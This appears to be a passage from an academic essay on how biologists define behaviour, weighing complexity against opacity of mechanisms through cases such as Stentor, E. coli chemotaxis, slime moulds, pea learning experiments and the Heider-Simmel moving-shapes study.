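Three generalisations about the plant illustrate this. "The stem bends towards the window" is no longer true if we close the curtains and switch on a lamp across the room. "The stem bends towards the brighter side" still holds then, but doesn't apply to a plant in the dark. "The stem grows faster on the side with more auxin" applies in the dark too. In the 1920s the botanist Frits Went cut the tips off oat seedlings and placed small blocks containing auxin on one side of the stumps. In the dark, the seedlings bent away from the side with the block.

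The last generalisation also goes into more detail than the first, but more detail does not always mean more range. A complete record of every molecule in one plant during one afternoon would not by itself let us work out what the plant would have done if we had moved the lamp. If we describe a spider as heading for the far edge of the table, we leave out almost everything about its legs, but we can predict roughly what it will do if a puff of air pushes it aside or someone puts a book in its way. *The ontological status of behaviour*, an article on early research into breakdowns of behaviour in laboratory animals, argues that one can describe neural activity in great detail and still not know what the activity is for, and that explaining something need not mean reducing it to its simplest parts.

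Having a short explanation that covers a wide range of cases is not enough to make something behaviour. The explanation that refers to the spider's destination fits that description, but so does "the beetle goes wherever the water takes it", which covers fast and slow currents, left and right bends, and even a dead beetle. We can rule out the beetle by asking how much the explanation has to include about the animal. Size, shape and weight are enough for the drifting beetle, whereas the explanation of the spider's path fails for a dead spider. That difference between the animals doesn't depend on which explanation we prefer.

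This still doesn't exclude the release of insulin from behaviour. "The pancreas releases more insulin when blood sugar rises" is short, covers a wide range of meals and depends on how the pancreas works. We need some further condition to exclude it, however detailed or wide-ranging the explanation is.

### Complexity or ignorance

In his doctoral thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, Martin Biehl (2017) names two features of a mechanism that may lead us to speak of behaviour. One is its complexity, and the other is its opacity, or how little an observer knows about it. The two usually go together because complex mechanisms take longer to work out, so ordinary examples like the spider's web fit both hypotheses equally well.

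They make different predictions about what happens when someone learns exactly how a thing works.

| Mechanism | If complexity invites the word "behaviour" | If opacity invites it |
|---|---|---|
| Complex and unknown | Behaviour, if people suspect the complexity | Behaviour |
| Complex and fully known | Still behaviour | No longer behaviour |
| Simple and unknown | Not behaviour, unless people imagine something complex | Behaviour |
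| Simple and fully known | Not behaviour | Not behaviour |

Someone who has never seen clockwork might say that a clockwork mouse is behaving, then change her mind after opening it. This doesn't show whether the mechanism's opacity or its complexity matters, because she learns what the mechanism is and that it is simple at the same time. A mechanism that turns out to be complicated is a much better test. If opacity matters, people should become less willing to speak of behaviour as they learn the details, however complicated they are. If complexity matters, people may become more willing, because many of them will have expected something simpler.

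Candea's (2019) remarks on the word "behaviour" support the opacity hypothesis. *Behaviour as a thing* argues that people move back and forth between two uses of the word. It can mean regular, repetitive action that one can treat as an object of study, or it can be a placeholder for something we do not yet know or understand. If we fully understood a mechanism, we would no longer need the placeholder. But the first sense would still apply, and might apply more easily, since knowing the mechanism often shows why an action is so regular.

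The history of botany also seems to support the idea that explaining a movement makes people less willing to call it behaviour. According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, nineteenth-century physiologists explained what plants do in purely chemical and mechanical terms. This made the idea of plant behaviour look doubtful, since plants seemed to react without deciding anything.

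However, those physiologists largely did not know how plants bend, since nobody had identified auxin, let alone the pigments that detect the light. They were confident that chemistry and mechanics would be enough to explain it, and perhaps assumed that the answer would be simple. Their doubts about plant behaviour therefore fit the complexity hypothesis at least as well. The doubts also predate them, since the same article traces the view of plants as passive back to Aristotle. It adds that Descartes compared all non-human organisms to automata, but scientists later founded a discipline to study animal behaviour.

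More recent research counts against the opacity hypothesis. Muszynski and Malaterre note that biologists can now explain the behaviour of some animals with very simple nervous systems down to particular molecules. A well-known example is the sea slug *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when touched nearby, and does so more strongly after a shock to the tail. Eric Kandel and his colleagues traced the stronger response to individual nerve cells, and then to a chemical signal that makes those cells release more transmitter. Neuroscientists who know these steps still call the withdrawal a behaviour. Botanists also know far more than their predecessors did about how plants bend, yet some are more willing to speak of plant behaviour.

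This evidence is not conclusive. Words often outlast the beliefs behind them (we still say that the sun rises), and people who study *Aplysia* have professional reasons to call their subject behaviour. Much besides knowledge of mechanisms also changes over a century. An experiment that taught only one of two groups of biologists how the plant bends would avoid these problems. The experimenters should also ask both groups how complex they think the cause is, because people who know nothing about a mechanism may assume that it is complex.

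A movement can also be "fully known" in its mechanism but not in its function. A physiologist might know every step by which a plant bends and still not know whether bending helps the plant or is only a side effect of growth. If function is what makes a movement behaviour, as Millikan holds, the physiologist can't tell whether the plant is behaving without finding out whether the bending has a function.

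If a movement counts as behaviour because its mechanism is opaque to the observer, the same movement can be behaviour for a child and not for the engineer standing next to her, and nothing in the moving thing makes it behaviour. If it counts because its mechanism is complex, someone who underestimates that complexity is mistaken about the thing itself. Judging by the evidence from sea slugs and plants, biologists do not seem to require opacity to speak of behaviour. Opacity may still affect what people say about unfamiliar things when they have little other information.

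### Measuring complexity

The complexity hypothesis would be more convincing if biologists had an agreed way to measure how complex a mechanism is. We could count parts, but a cat's pancreas contains many millions of insulin-producing cells, while the central nervous system of a large spider has around a hundred thousand nerve cells. By that count, producing insulin is more complex than building a web. If we counted kinds of part or the connections between parts instead, building a web would probably be more complex. We could also use the length of the shortest full description, but then a gas would score very high, because the positions of its molecules follow no pattern that would shorten the description.

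The count also depends on how finely we divide the mechanism. Mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms, as Röhl points out, so the pancreas can count as one part, millions of cells or a far greater number of molecules. Röhl also notes that definitions of a mechanism that rely on starting and finishing conditions are hard to apply to cycles. Insulin release is part of a cycle, because insulin lowers the blood sugar that triggered its release. This makes the inputs hard to count as well, since each output helps to set the next input.

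Researchers who compare the minds of different species have the same problem. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* accepts that biological complexity is very hard to define and measure, and that cognitive complexity is harder still. The article keeps the term because it is useful. For example, researchers demand stronger evidence before crediting an animal with an ability they regard as complex than before accepting a supposedly simpler explanation. The article leaves open whether complexity increases smoothly or in jumps. If it increases in jumps, one axis of behaviour-space would have steps, and some of the sharp lines that Muszynski and Malaterre hoped to avoid might return.

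A rough notion of complexity may be enough for some purposes. We can see without a formula that web-building takes more machinery than drifting. But we can make such comparisons confidently only where biologists already agree about what counts as behaviour. In the disputed cases, such as the plant and the alga, different measures could easily rank them differently, and we would have to choose which measure to use.

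### Why these axes

Even a perfect measure of complexity would leave open why behaviour should vary with it. Speed, reversibility, the share of the organism that takes part and the ability to correct for disturbances also come in degrees, and each has some claim to be an axis along which behaviour varies. Muszynski and Malaterre answer that their three features explain biologists' intuitions. This is a reasonable basis for describing how biologists think, but those intuitions conflict, and the insulin case suggests that the three features don't capture all of them.

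Placing behaviour on a spectrum does not by itself settle where the spectrum ends, and other graded schemes lead to different results. *Behaviour-based Knowledge Systems* also arranges animal behaviour by increasing complexity, but its lowest level consists of "vegetative" behaviours such as breathing and metabolism. On that scheme, insulin production is presumably a simple kind of behaviour, and most of the biologists surveyed were wrong to exclude it. The same work takes its definition from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who define behaviour as an observer's description of how a system changes in relation to its environment.

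An axis based on mechanism is also a strange choice for biologists who are mainly interested in what behaviour achieves. Cahill (2015), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, observes that biologists take it for granted that many different mechanisms can produce behaviour. If two species of insect both hide when a shadow passes over them, one using a few nerve cells and the other a much larger network, an ecologist who studies how prey avoid predators would treat the two responses alike. In behaviour-space, the second insect's hiding is behaviour to a higher degree, though it protects the insect no better.

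Muszynski and Malaterre could reply that they are improving the concept for certain purposes and that ecologists may need another. They list conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts to make them more useful, among the topics of *Best behaviour*. If that is their aim, the axes need to help with some task. Levitis and colleagues mention several tasks for which biologists need to know what behaviour is, including planning a course, advertising a job and drawing up an ethogram, a catalogue of everything a species does. Each requires deciding what to include. A biologist who learns that a leaf movement is behaviour to a moderate degree still has to decide whether to put it in the catalogue.

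It is also unclear whose explanation should determine where a phenomenon is placed. Muszynski and Malaterre (2020) describe several ways in which biologists might have more than one good explanation of the same thing. Each explanation represents only part of what it explains. They report the philosopher Ronald Giere's comparison with colour vision, in which different species see colours differently and none sees the "correct" ones. If each explanation leaves something out, explanations may also differ in how many parts and inputs they give the mechanism.

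The philosopher Sandra Mitchell holds that any particular event has only one causal history, and that one can in principle combine different explanations of it into a complete account. The plant on the windowsill would then have a single place in behaviour-space, even if nobody yet knew where. Helen Longino, by contrast, thinks that different approaches divide up the causes of a behaviour in ways that may be impossible to combine or even compare. If she is right, a geneticist and an ecologist could place the same bending stem at different points without either being wrong, and further explanation would not resolve the difference.

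## Studies of organisms without brains

Single cells, slime moulds and plants have no nervous system, and in a few cases biologists can trace their movements from the stimulus to the molecules that produce them. These cases are a further test of whether biologists stop calling a movement behaviour once they know how it comes about.

### Forced movements

Biologists were arguing about the movements of simple organisms more than a century ago. In 1906, Columbia University Press published books by two of the main opponents, Loeb's *The Dynamics of Living Matter* and Jennings's *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*, in the same series.

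The physiologist Jacques Loeb explained many animal movements as tropisms, a word that botanists use for the bending of plants. In the version that Jennings attacks, a stimulus acts directly on the part of the body it reaches. If light falls on an animal's left side, the muscles or cilia on that side work harder, or less hard, than those on the right. On this view, the light forces the animal to turn until both sides receive the same amount of light, and the animal then moves straight towards the light or away from it.

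The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings found that this theory fitted single cells badly. When a paramecium meets an irritating chemical, it turns towards a fixed side of its body, wherever the chemical is, instead of directly away from it. It then sets off in a new direction, and if that doesn't take it out of the chemical, it turns again. Jennings called this the method of trial.

Jennings admitted one exception. An electric current passing through the water makes the cilia on different parts of a paramecium beat against one another, much as the theory of tropisms would predict. The cell loses its usual coordination and seems, in his words, to be "trying to do two opposed things at once". He pointed out that a current can also make a person's muscles contract, and that nobody takes such contractions as typical of human behaviour.

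One of Loeb's experiments shows why he and Jennings disagreed. Loeb laid a sea anemone, *Cerianthus*, on its side on a wire mesh. It pushed its foot down through the mesh and raised its head. When he turned the mesh over, it bent round again, and after several turns it had woven itself in and out of the wire. Gravity seems to explain this well, but Loeb also found that the anemone would stay in a horizontal test-tube if the glass touched its sides, and would leave a suitable place if it got no food. Jennings concluded that the anemone's position depends on several conditions at once, some of them inside it.

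Jennings accepted that these movements have physical causes. He wrote that the movements of *Hydra*, a small relative of the sea anemones, are forced only in the sense in which everything that happens is forced. People sit, stand or lie down depending on their present state and their past, and he thought the same was true of *Hydra*. He defined behaviour as the general bodily movements of organisms, and said that no sharp line separates it from physiology. He therefore disagreed with Loeb about what kind of causes explain a movement, and especially about how much depends on the state of the organism.

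### Stentor in 1906 and 2019

Jennings's best-known evidence came from *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped single cell just large enough to see without a microscope. It attaches itself to pond debris, lives partly inside a tube of mucus, and uses its cilia to create a current that draws food towards its mouth. Jennings released a cloud of carmine, a powdered red dye, into this current. The cell usually responded in the following order.

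1. For a short time nothing changed, and the cell took in the grains as it would food.
2. It bent to one side, often twisting two or three times on its stalk.
3. Its cilia briefly reversed, which drove the grains away from its mouth.
4. It contracted into its tube and stayed there for about half a minute.
5. After contracting repeatedly, it broke its attachment, swam away and made a new tube elsewhere.

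When the *Stentor* cell came out of its tube and met the carmine again, it contracted at once instead of bending as it had before. It might contract repeatedly for ten or fifteen minutes before it left. Because the carmine was the same, Jennings inferred that the cell had changed. He could see no change in its structure, so he described the change as one between "physiological states", and thought *Stentor* must have at least five of them.

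Jennings also tried to rule out tiredness. If he touched *Stentor* lightly with a thin glass rod, it might contract a few times and then stop, but a stronger stimulus could keep it contracting for an hour or more. It had not lost sensitivity to the rod either, because it began to bend away. Jennings compared these changes to learning in higher animals, but noted that they seemed to last only a short time.

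In 1967 the psychologists Reynierse and Walsh reported that they had failed to reproduce the sequence. They could not obtain *Stentor roeselii* and instead used *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim freely and swam off whenever they added carmine. Many biologists nevertheless took their result as a refutation.

Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the work with the right species, collected from a pond near Manchester. Carmine rarely affected their cells, so they tried several other materials and settled on tiny polystyrene beads in a solution of sodium azide, which is toxic. They released pulses of beads near each cell through a fine glass needle and filmed the cell's movements.

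They saw all the responses that Jennings had described, but few cells went through the whole sequence. Forty-four cells detached, all after contracting, and 30 of them had also reversed their cilia or bent. Of the 44 cells that both contracted and showed one of these milder responses, 40 showed the milder response first.

Dexter and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the counts by comparing them with tosses of a fair coin. In 44 tosses, the expected number of heads is 22, with a standard deviation of √44/2, or about 3.3. Forty is 5.4 standard deviations above 22, which is very strong evidence that the milder responses tend to come first. Thirty is 2.4 standard deviations above 22, but this is less informative because there is no particular reason to expect a cell without a hierarchy of responses to bend or reverse its cilia in half of all cases.

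They also examined whether cells detached or stayed attached after a contraction. If the chance of detaching is *p* each time, the proportion of cells still attached after *k* contractions should be (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The results fitted this curve closely with *p* at about 0.50, which is consistent with each cell having an even chance of detaching after every contraction, regardless of how many came before.

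This result is hard to reconcile with Jennings's comparison to learning. He thought that a cell leaves because milder measures have failed, but on the coin-toss model a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to leave than one that has contracted once. The past still matters earlier in the sequence, since bending usually comes before contraction. The real chance of detaching may well be lower than one half, because the curve leaves out cells that contracted many times and stayed, including one that contracted 20 times after a single pulse.

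Sims (2023) points out in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism* that *Stentor* meets neither carmine nor polystyrene beads in the wild. The experiments therefore don't show what the sequence is a response to in a pond, or whether it occurs there at all. This matters for an account like Millikan's, on which a movement is behaviour only if it has a biological function. It matters less for Frankfurt's, because researchers can observe in the laboratory whether a cell compensates for interference.

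Dexter and colleagues describe Jennings's experiments as evidence for agency, by which they mean a cell's capacity to make decisions, and contrast this with Loeb's view that life is merely physical chemistry. Nobody yet knows how *Stentor* produces the sequence, though Dexter and colleagues suggest that its electrically excitable membrane and the layer beneath it are responsible. Someone who thinks we call something behaviour only when we don't know its mechanism could therefore argue that this is the only reason we attribute behaviour to *Stentor*.

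### A bacterium with a known mechanism

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a much better test, because biologists know more about how it moves towards food than about almost any other movement of a whole organism.

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, seen from behind, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line. This movement, called a run, typically lasts about a second. When one or more of the flagella turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. The next run starts in a new and largely random direction.

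The bacterium gets closer to food without steering towards it. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so its runs towards food last longer than its runs away. Suppose a cell in a narrow channel swims at 20 micrometres a second, for 1.5 seconds when it happens to be heading towards food and for one second when it is heading away. After one run in each direction, it is 10 micrometres closer to the food.

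To do this, the cell must detect when conditions are improving. It is too short to reliably compare the concentration at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with that of the last few seconds.

1. Receptors in the membrane bind molecules of an attractant, such as certain sugars or amino acids.
2. When they have little attractant bound to them, the receptors keep an enzyme called CheA active. CheA attaches phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY.
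3. CheY with phosphate attached drifts through the cell to the motors that turn the flagella. There it makes clockwise rotation more likely, so the cell tumbles.
4. When more attractant binds, CheA becomes less active. Another enzyme keeps removing phosphate from CheY, so the cell soon has less of the active form and runs for longer.
5. Meanwhile, other enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors, which gradually brings CheA back to its usual level of activity. The cell then tumbles at its normal rate again, even though there is still more attractant than before.

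The last step provides a simple kind of memory. The number of methyl groups reflects how much attractant there was a short time ago, while the amount bound to the receptors reflects how much there is now. The cell's rate of tumbling depends on the difference.

This explanation is detailed, and it is also deep by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard because it covers many changes that an experimenter could make. For example, removing CheY makes the cell swim smoothly and almost never tumble, while removing the enzymes that add and take away methyl groups stops it from adapting properly to a steady concentration.

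Biologists still call this behaviour. In *Emergence of behaviour in a self-organized living matter network*, Fleig, Kramar and colleagues list bacteria among the organisms without nervous systems that move readily between many behaviours. A fairly high proportion of respondents in the survey of three societies also counted algae swimming as behaviour. If biologists needed the word only while the mechanism was obscure, *E. coli* should have been one of the first organisms they stopped using it for.

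Knowing the mechanism has also helped to settle what the bacterium responds to. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler showed that mutants unable to use the sugar galactose still swim towards it. The cell therefore detects the sugar itself rather than a benefit from eating it. On the self-maintenance account, such a cell is making a mistake, since the sugar does nothing to sustain it. A supporter of Loeb might reply that the mutant shows the movement was mechanical all along, and Adler's result fits either description.

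Researchers sometimes call *Paramecium* a swimming neuron. *An electrophysiological and kinematic model of Paramecium, the “swimming neuron”* includes a simulation of the voltage change that makes the cell back away from an obstacle. The current that triggers this change grows as more of the membrane touches the obstacle, and stops when the cell retreats. The cell's movement therefore partly determines the stimulus, so one cannot explain the movement as a response to a fixed stimulus.

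Paramecia respond to temperature much as *E. coli* responds to sugar. According to *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, a paramecium backs up and changes direction more often when the water moves away from the temperature at which the cell grew, and less often when it moves closer. The cells therefore collect near that temperature. This fits Jennings's method of trial, and the behaviour now has an electrical explanation.

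### Slime moulds

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is also a single cell, but it can grow to tens of centimetres across. It forms a network of tubes that contract and relax about every 100 seconds, pushing fluid back and forth.

Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) tested whether slime moulds habituate, meaning that they gradually stop responding to something harmless. The slime moulds had to cross a bridge of jelly to reach food. The bridge contained quinine for one group, caffeine for another, and neither for a control group. Both substances are bitter, and the slime moulds exposed to them were slow to cross at first. Over about six days they became as quick as the controls. After two days without the substance, they were again slow to cross a bridge containing it.

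Tiredness or general damage might explain a weaker response, so the experimenters also switched the substances. Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, and those used to caffeine still hesitated at quinine. This is a stronger control than Jennings had for *Stentor*. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports later work which found that a slime mould can fuse with another and pass on what it has acquired. According to the same review, the mechanisms behind such abilities in single cells mostly remain unclear.

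Fleig and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind something simpler, how a slime mould moves. They photographed a network every three seconds and used principal component analysis to break down its changing shape into basic patterns, or modes, that add together in varying amounts to reproduce each picture. A few modes are often enough to describe how an animal moves. For the slime mould there was no clear cut-off, and it took about 70 of 1,500 modes, on average, to account for 90% of the contraction.

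Fleig and colleagues then placed a pellet of dead bacteria, which slime moulds eat, near the network. Growth near the food sped up while the old front on the other side shrank. At the same time, a pattern involving the thick tubes between the two regions became prominent. The slime mould grew or moved steadily when one or a few patterns dominated. Many patterns were active at once during the short periods in between, which they interpret as transitions from one behaviour to another.

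A second specimen, trimmed to a single tube, made the connection clearer. Two patterns dominated it, one shaped roughly like a sine wave and the other like a cosine wave. If only one is active, the contraction has the form sin(*kx*)·cos(*ωt*), where *x* is the position along the tube and *t* is time. This is a standing wave. The tube squeezes and relaxes in place and moves little fluid overall. If the other is equally active but a quarter of a cycle out of step, the sum is

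sin(*kx*)·cos(*ωt*) + cos(*kx*)·sin(*ωt*) = sin(*kx* + *ωt*),

which is a wave that travels to the left and carries fluid with it. In the recording, neither end of the tube changed much while a single pattern dominated. When both were equally active, the left end, where the food was, grew and the right end drew back.

Fleig and colleagues studied only one network and one tube. They calculated the flow from the contractions instead of measuring it, and they changed the food rather than the contractions. The results fit the idea that the contractions produce the movement, and the physics makes this very plausible, but showing it would require altering the contractions directly. They do not explain how the food changes the pattern.

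They call their subject "the origin of behaviour" and treat the contractions as producing the behaviour. They don't seem to consider that explaining it successfully might turn it into something other than behaviour. Their slime mould raises a different difficulty for definitions. It moves by extending some parts of its body and withdrawing others, so its movement and its change of shape are the same process. A rule that separates behaviour from growth is hard to apply to it, and even harder to apply to a plant.

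### Growth as behaviour

Levitis and colleagues exclude from behaviour whatever is easier to understand as development. Cvrčková and colleagues argue that this leaves plants with hardly any behaviour except rare rapid movements, such as the folding of *Mimosa pudica* leaves. They suspect that biologists tacitly assume behaviour must involve movement, preferably fast movement, whereas plants move mainly by growing.

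Cvrčková and colleagues would count growth as behaviour only when it has several possible outcomes and what happens depends partly on the organism's surroundings and past. A root that meets a stone qualifies, as does a dormant bud that may or may not sprout. The early growth of an animal embryo and the formation of a single flower do not, because they follow a strict plan. Simply deleting the exclusion of developmental change from the definition of Levitis and colleagues would make all such change behaviour, and Cvrčková and colleagues accept that biologists who study animals would never agree to that.

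They define behaviour as the "observable consequences of the choices a living entity makes" in response to stimuli inside or outside it. A choice here is only the taking of one of at least two possible courses, and it doesn't require a mind. Even a genetic switch makes a choice in this sense if its chance of flipping depends on outside stimuli and the organism's state. They say "living entity" rather than "whole organism" because it is often unclear what counts as one individual plant, and because biologists already speak of the behaviour of single cells within a body.

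The definition works well for the root, but it also includes much that most biologists reject. A rabbit's coat grows thick or thin depending on the season, so the winter coat seems to be the result of a choice. A cell in a cat's pancreas is a living entity, and whether it releases insulin depends on the sugar around it and its own condition. The switch from glucose to lactose in *E. coli*, which DiFrisco and Gawne refuse to call a decision, is clearly one under this definition. Cvrčková and colleagues could reply that growing a winter coat follows a fixed plan, but then they would need to say how much flexibility is enough.

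The definition is also somewhat circular. It is explained by saying that living entities are autonomous agents, so anyone using it to find out which things are agents would already have to know which things are agents.

### Do peas learn?

In 2016 the ecologist Monica Gagliano and her colleagues reported that pea seedlings can learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs did. The seedlings grew in Y-shaped mazes, with a lamp and a small fan that the experimenters could attach to either arm. For three days the experimenters turned on the fan before the lamp. The two were always on the same arm for some seedlings and always on opposite arms for others. Then the experimenters ran the fan alone, just as each seedling was about to grow into one of the arms.

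The two kinds of training help distinguish learning from a fixed response to moving air. If peas grow towards or away from moving air regardless of training, all the seedlings should respond to the fan in the same way. If they have learned where the fan predicts light, the first group should grow towards the fan and the second away from it. Most of the trained seedlings grew into the arm where the fan predicted light, while the fan made no difference to untrained ones.

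Kasey Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and judged the results without knowing how each plant had been trained. He found no evidence that the trained peas had learned anything from the fan. Gagliano and her colleagues replied that his protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning, and Markel defended it. The original result was surprising, and a larger, blinded study did not reproduce it. That is a good reason to withhold belief until someone else reproduces it, although one failed replication doesn't prove that peas can't learn.

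Dexter and colleagues note that reports of associative learning in ciliates, the group of single-celled organisms that includes *Stentor* and *Paramecium*, have repeatedly failed to replicate, although habituation in single cells is well established. A failed replication can be a poor reason to abandon a finding, since the best-known failure to replicate work on *Stentor* used a different species from the original. That explanation does not apply to Markel's failed replication, which used peas, as the original study did.

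Whether plants behave depends very little on whether the trained peas learned. Both sides agree that peas grow towards light, and most definitions that count this as behaviour do not require learning. Cvrčková and colleagues would call the trained peas' growth behaviour even if the peas had grown at random. Levitis and colleagues could accept that the peas had learned and still ask whether their growth was easier to understand as development.

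### Plant intelligence

Two articles published in September 2026 take opposite sides on whether plants are intelligent. Trewavas (2026) argues in *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* that they are. He uses David Stenhouse's 1974 definition of animal intelligence, "adaptively variable behavior during the lifetime of the individual". Behaviour is adaptive if it makes survival more likely. A zebra that runs from a lion is intelligent by this definition, and so is an amoeba that eats a dormant *Euglena* cell but rejects a grain of sand of the same size.

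His main example from plants comes from Sonia Sultan's experiments with *Polygonum cespitosum*, a small weed. Inbred plants grew far more root and much less shoot in dry soil than in good conditions, and in shade they grew leaves with a much larger area. Trewavas says the plant has perceived the lack of water or light and understood its meaning, because it responds in a way that helps make up for the lack.

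Trewavas counts any organism as intelligent if it varies what it does in ways that help it survive, and he accepts that "life itself is intelligent". By this definition, *E. coli* is clearly intelligent, and saying that an organism "understood" its situation adds nothing to saying that its response was useful. Nobody disputes that plants adjust to their surroundings, so no experiment on learning could show that they lack intelligence in this sense. Trewavas thinks that definitions of intelligence agree so well that the subject should no longer be controversial, but his critics usually mean something more demanding by the word.

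In *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, Claudia Rosciglione accepts that plants behave but denies that they are intelligent in the strong sense, which involves conscious, deliberate or representational problem-solving. By behaviour she means, roughly, a measurable change that depends on information from the environment and affects how the plant interacts with it afterwards. This can be a change in growth, a movement or the release of a chemical. She describes such behaviour as adaptive regulation spread through the whole plant, with hormones and electrical signals coordinating the parts.

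She allows that some plant behaviour may be cognitive in a minimal sense that does not involve consciousness. To qualify, the plant must combine several signals, choose flexibly among responses, and keep or use information after the stimulus has gone. It must also adjust as a whole organism in a way that a simple stimulus-response description cannot adequately capture.

*E. coli* comes close to meeting these conditions. It combines signals from several kinds of receptor, and its methyl groups record the recent past. It is harder to say whether a stimulus-response description is adequate for it. Loeb would probably have thought so, while Jennings would have pointed to the cell's changing internal state. This last condition depends on which descriptions we have and what we want from them, whereas anyone with the right equipment can check whether a cell keeps a record.

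Trewavas and Rosciglione largely agree about what plants do. Both describe plants that detect many features of their surroundings and adjust their growth to suit them, and both think this counts as behaviour. They disagree about what else something needs to count as intelligent. The philosopher Jonny Lee prefers a piecemeal approach, which considers abilities one at a time instead of asking whether plants in general have minds. One could then accept that plants adjust to drought but doubt that peas learn by association, without using the word "intelligence".

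### Choosing a criterion

The table compares two definitions of behaviour. Each verdict on whether a case counts as behaviour follows from the definition's wording, except where Levitis and colleagues or Cvrčková and colleagues have discussed the case themselves.

| Case | How well biologists know the mechanism | Levitis and colleagues | Cvrčková and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stentor* leaves its tube | Poorly | Behaviour | Behaviour |
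| *E. coli* swims towards sugar | Very well | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| A slime mould moves towards food | Partly | Behaviour, unless it is easier to understand as growth | Behaviour |
| A root grows round a stone | Partly | Not behaviour, if it is easier to understand as development | Behaviour |
| *E. coli* switches from glucose to lactose | Very well | Unclear | Behaviour |
| A rabbit grows its winter coat | Partly | Not behaviour | Apparently behaviour |

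How much biologists know about the mechanism makes little difference to whether a response counts as behaviour. The swimming bacterium's mechanism is much better understood than that of *Stentor*, but both definitions include both organisms' responses. The two *E. coli* cases are about equally well understood, yet only one is clearly behaviour for Levitis and colleagues. A response with a known mechanism can therefore still be behaviour, both under the definitions and in biologists' practice. The clause about development is an exception, because a better explanation of how a root grows might change whether its growth is easier to understand as development or as behaviour.

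Experiments can show whether an organism has a particular property. Adler found out what *E. coli* detects, the quinine bridge experiment showed that slime moulds habituate to one substance at a time, and further work could show exactly how a root corrects its course. Suppose the root turned out to use feedback just as *E. coli* does. A botanist could take this as proof that the root behaves, and Levitis and colleagues could say that some development involves feedback, without either misreading the experiment.

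Cvrčková and colleagues suggest distinguishing the study of behaviour from physiology and developmental biology by its methods and point of view rather than its subject, so that one event could belong to all three. This explains why a biologist can know every step of chemotaxis and still study it as behaviour. But by the same reasoning, even a cat's release of insulin would count as behaviour if someone studied it from that point of view.

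## Experiments on when people see agency, and the warning against anthropomorphism

When biologists decide whether a root or a bacterium behaves, something about them as observers may affect the decision. Psychologists can test this more directly than one can by reading the history of botany, because they can show everyone the same thing and change only what each person knows about it or wants from it.

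### Moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the shapes out of cardboard, moved them a short distance at a time on a glass plate and photographed them after each move. All the movement therefore came from outside the shapes, as it does for the beetle in the current.

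They asked 34 undergraduates, all women, to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The others described living beings, usually people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who goes into a room to get out of the way. One man follows her in, but she escapes with the other, and the man left behind breaks down the walls in a rage.

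These 33 students all saw the triangles fight, and all reported that the shapes moved the door rather than the reverse. The screen showed only a triangle and a line moving together, so the students themselves supplied the idea that one was moving the other.

Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and then asked about the characters. Thirty-five of them (97%) described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. Thirty-three (92%) thought the disc went into the house to protect itself or because the fight frightened it. Half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. Because the students had been told to interpret the movements this way, these figures measure how closely they agreed about the story, not how readily they see people in moving shapes.

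A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and all but two described human actions. Their stories varied much more. In one, a prisoner escapes from his executioner, and in another a husband and wife argue over their child. But this group also had a strong hint, because they were asked what kind of person each shape was.

Heider and Simmel suggest that timing and contact explain much of what people saw. A sudden impact looks like a blow, and shapes that arrive and leave together seem to belong together. They call this analysis tentative and did not compare their film with one in which the shapes moved at random. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers used the same film, so some of their findings may depend on its plot.

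The mechanism behind the film is very simple, which counts against the idea that people see agency only where the real mechanism is complex. It's less clear what the film shows about opacity. The students presumably knew that someone had made the film and that triangles don't have feelings. Their impression of a fight may be like a visual illusion, which persists after we learn how it works. An explanation might therefore change what people would seriously assert without changing what they see.

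The story was also a useful way to describe the film. Heider and Simmel used a few human terms in their list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. In a later remark quoted by Waytz and his colleagues, Heider wrote that the events are chaotic when seen as mere movements but become unified when the shapes are seen as having motives. This helps explain why people talk as if the cardboard shapes had motives, even though they have none.

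### Why people anthropomorphise

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental traits to something that is not human. In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people do this, which names three influences.

- Elicited agent knowledge is what people know about themselves and other humans, and how readily a thing brings it to mind. A robot with a face does so more readily than a box. Children know much more about people than about other animals, and they anthropomorphise more than adults do.
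- Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Epley gives the example, in Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, of a car that will not start. Drivers give no thought to a car that starts, but they get angry with one that doesn't, as if it had a mind.
- Sociality motivation is the desire for company. On this theory, lonely people should be more inclined to treat pets and gadgets as human.

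Effectance motivation matters most for the opacity hypothesis, the idea that people speak of behaviour or agency because they don't know the mechanism. Some earlier experiments had suggested a connection. For example, people who could not control a set of moving marbles described them more in terms of intentions than people who could. But the experimenters counted words, so the people without control may just have had more to say.

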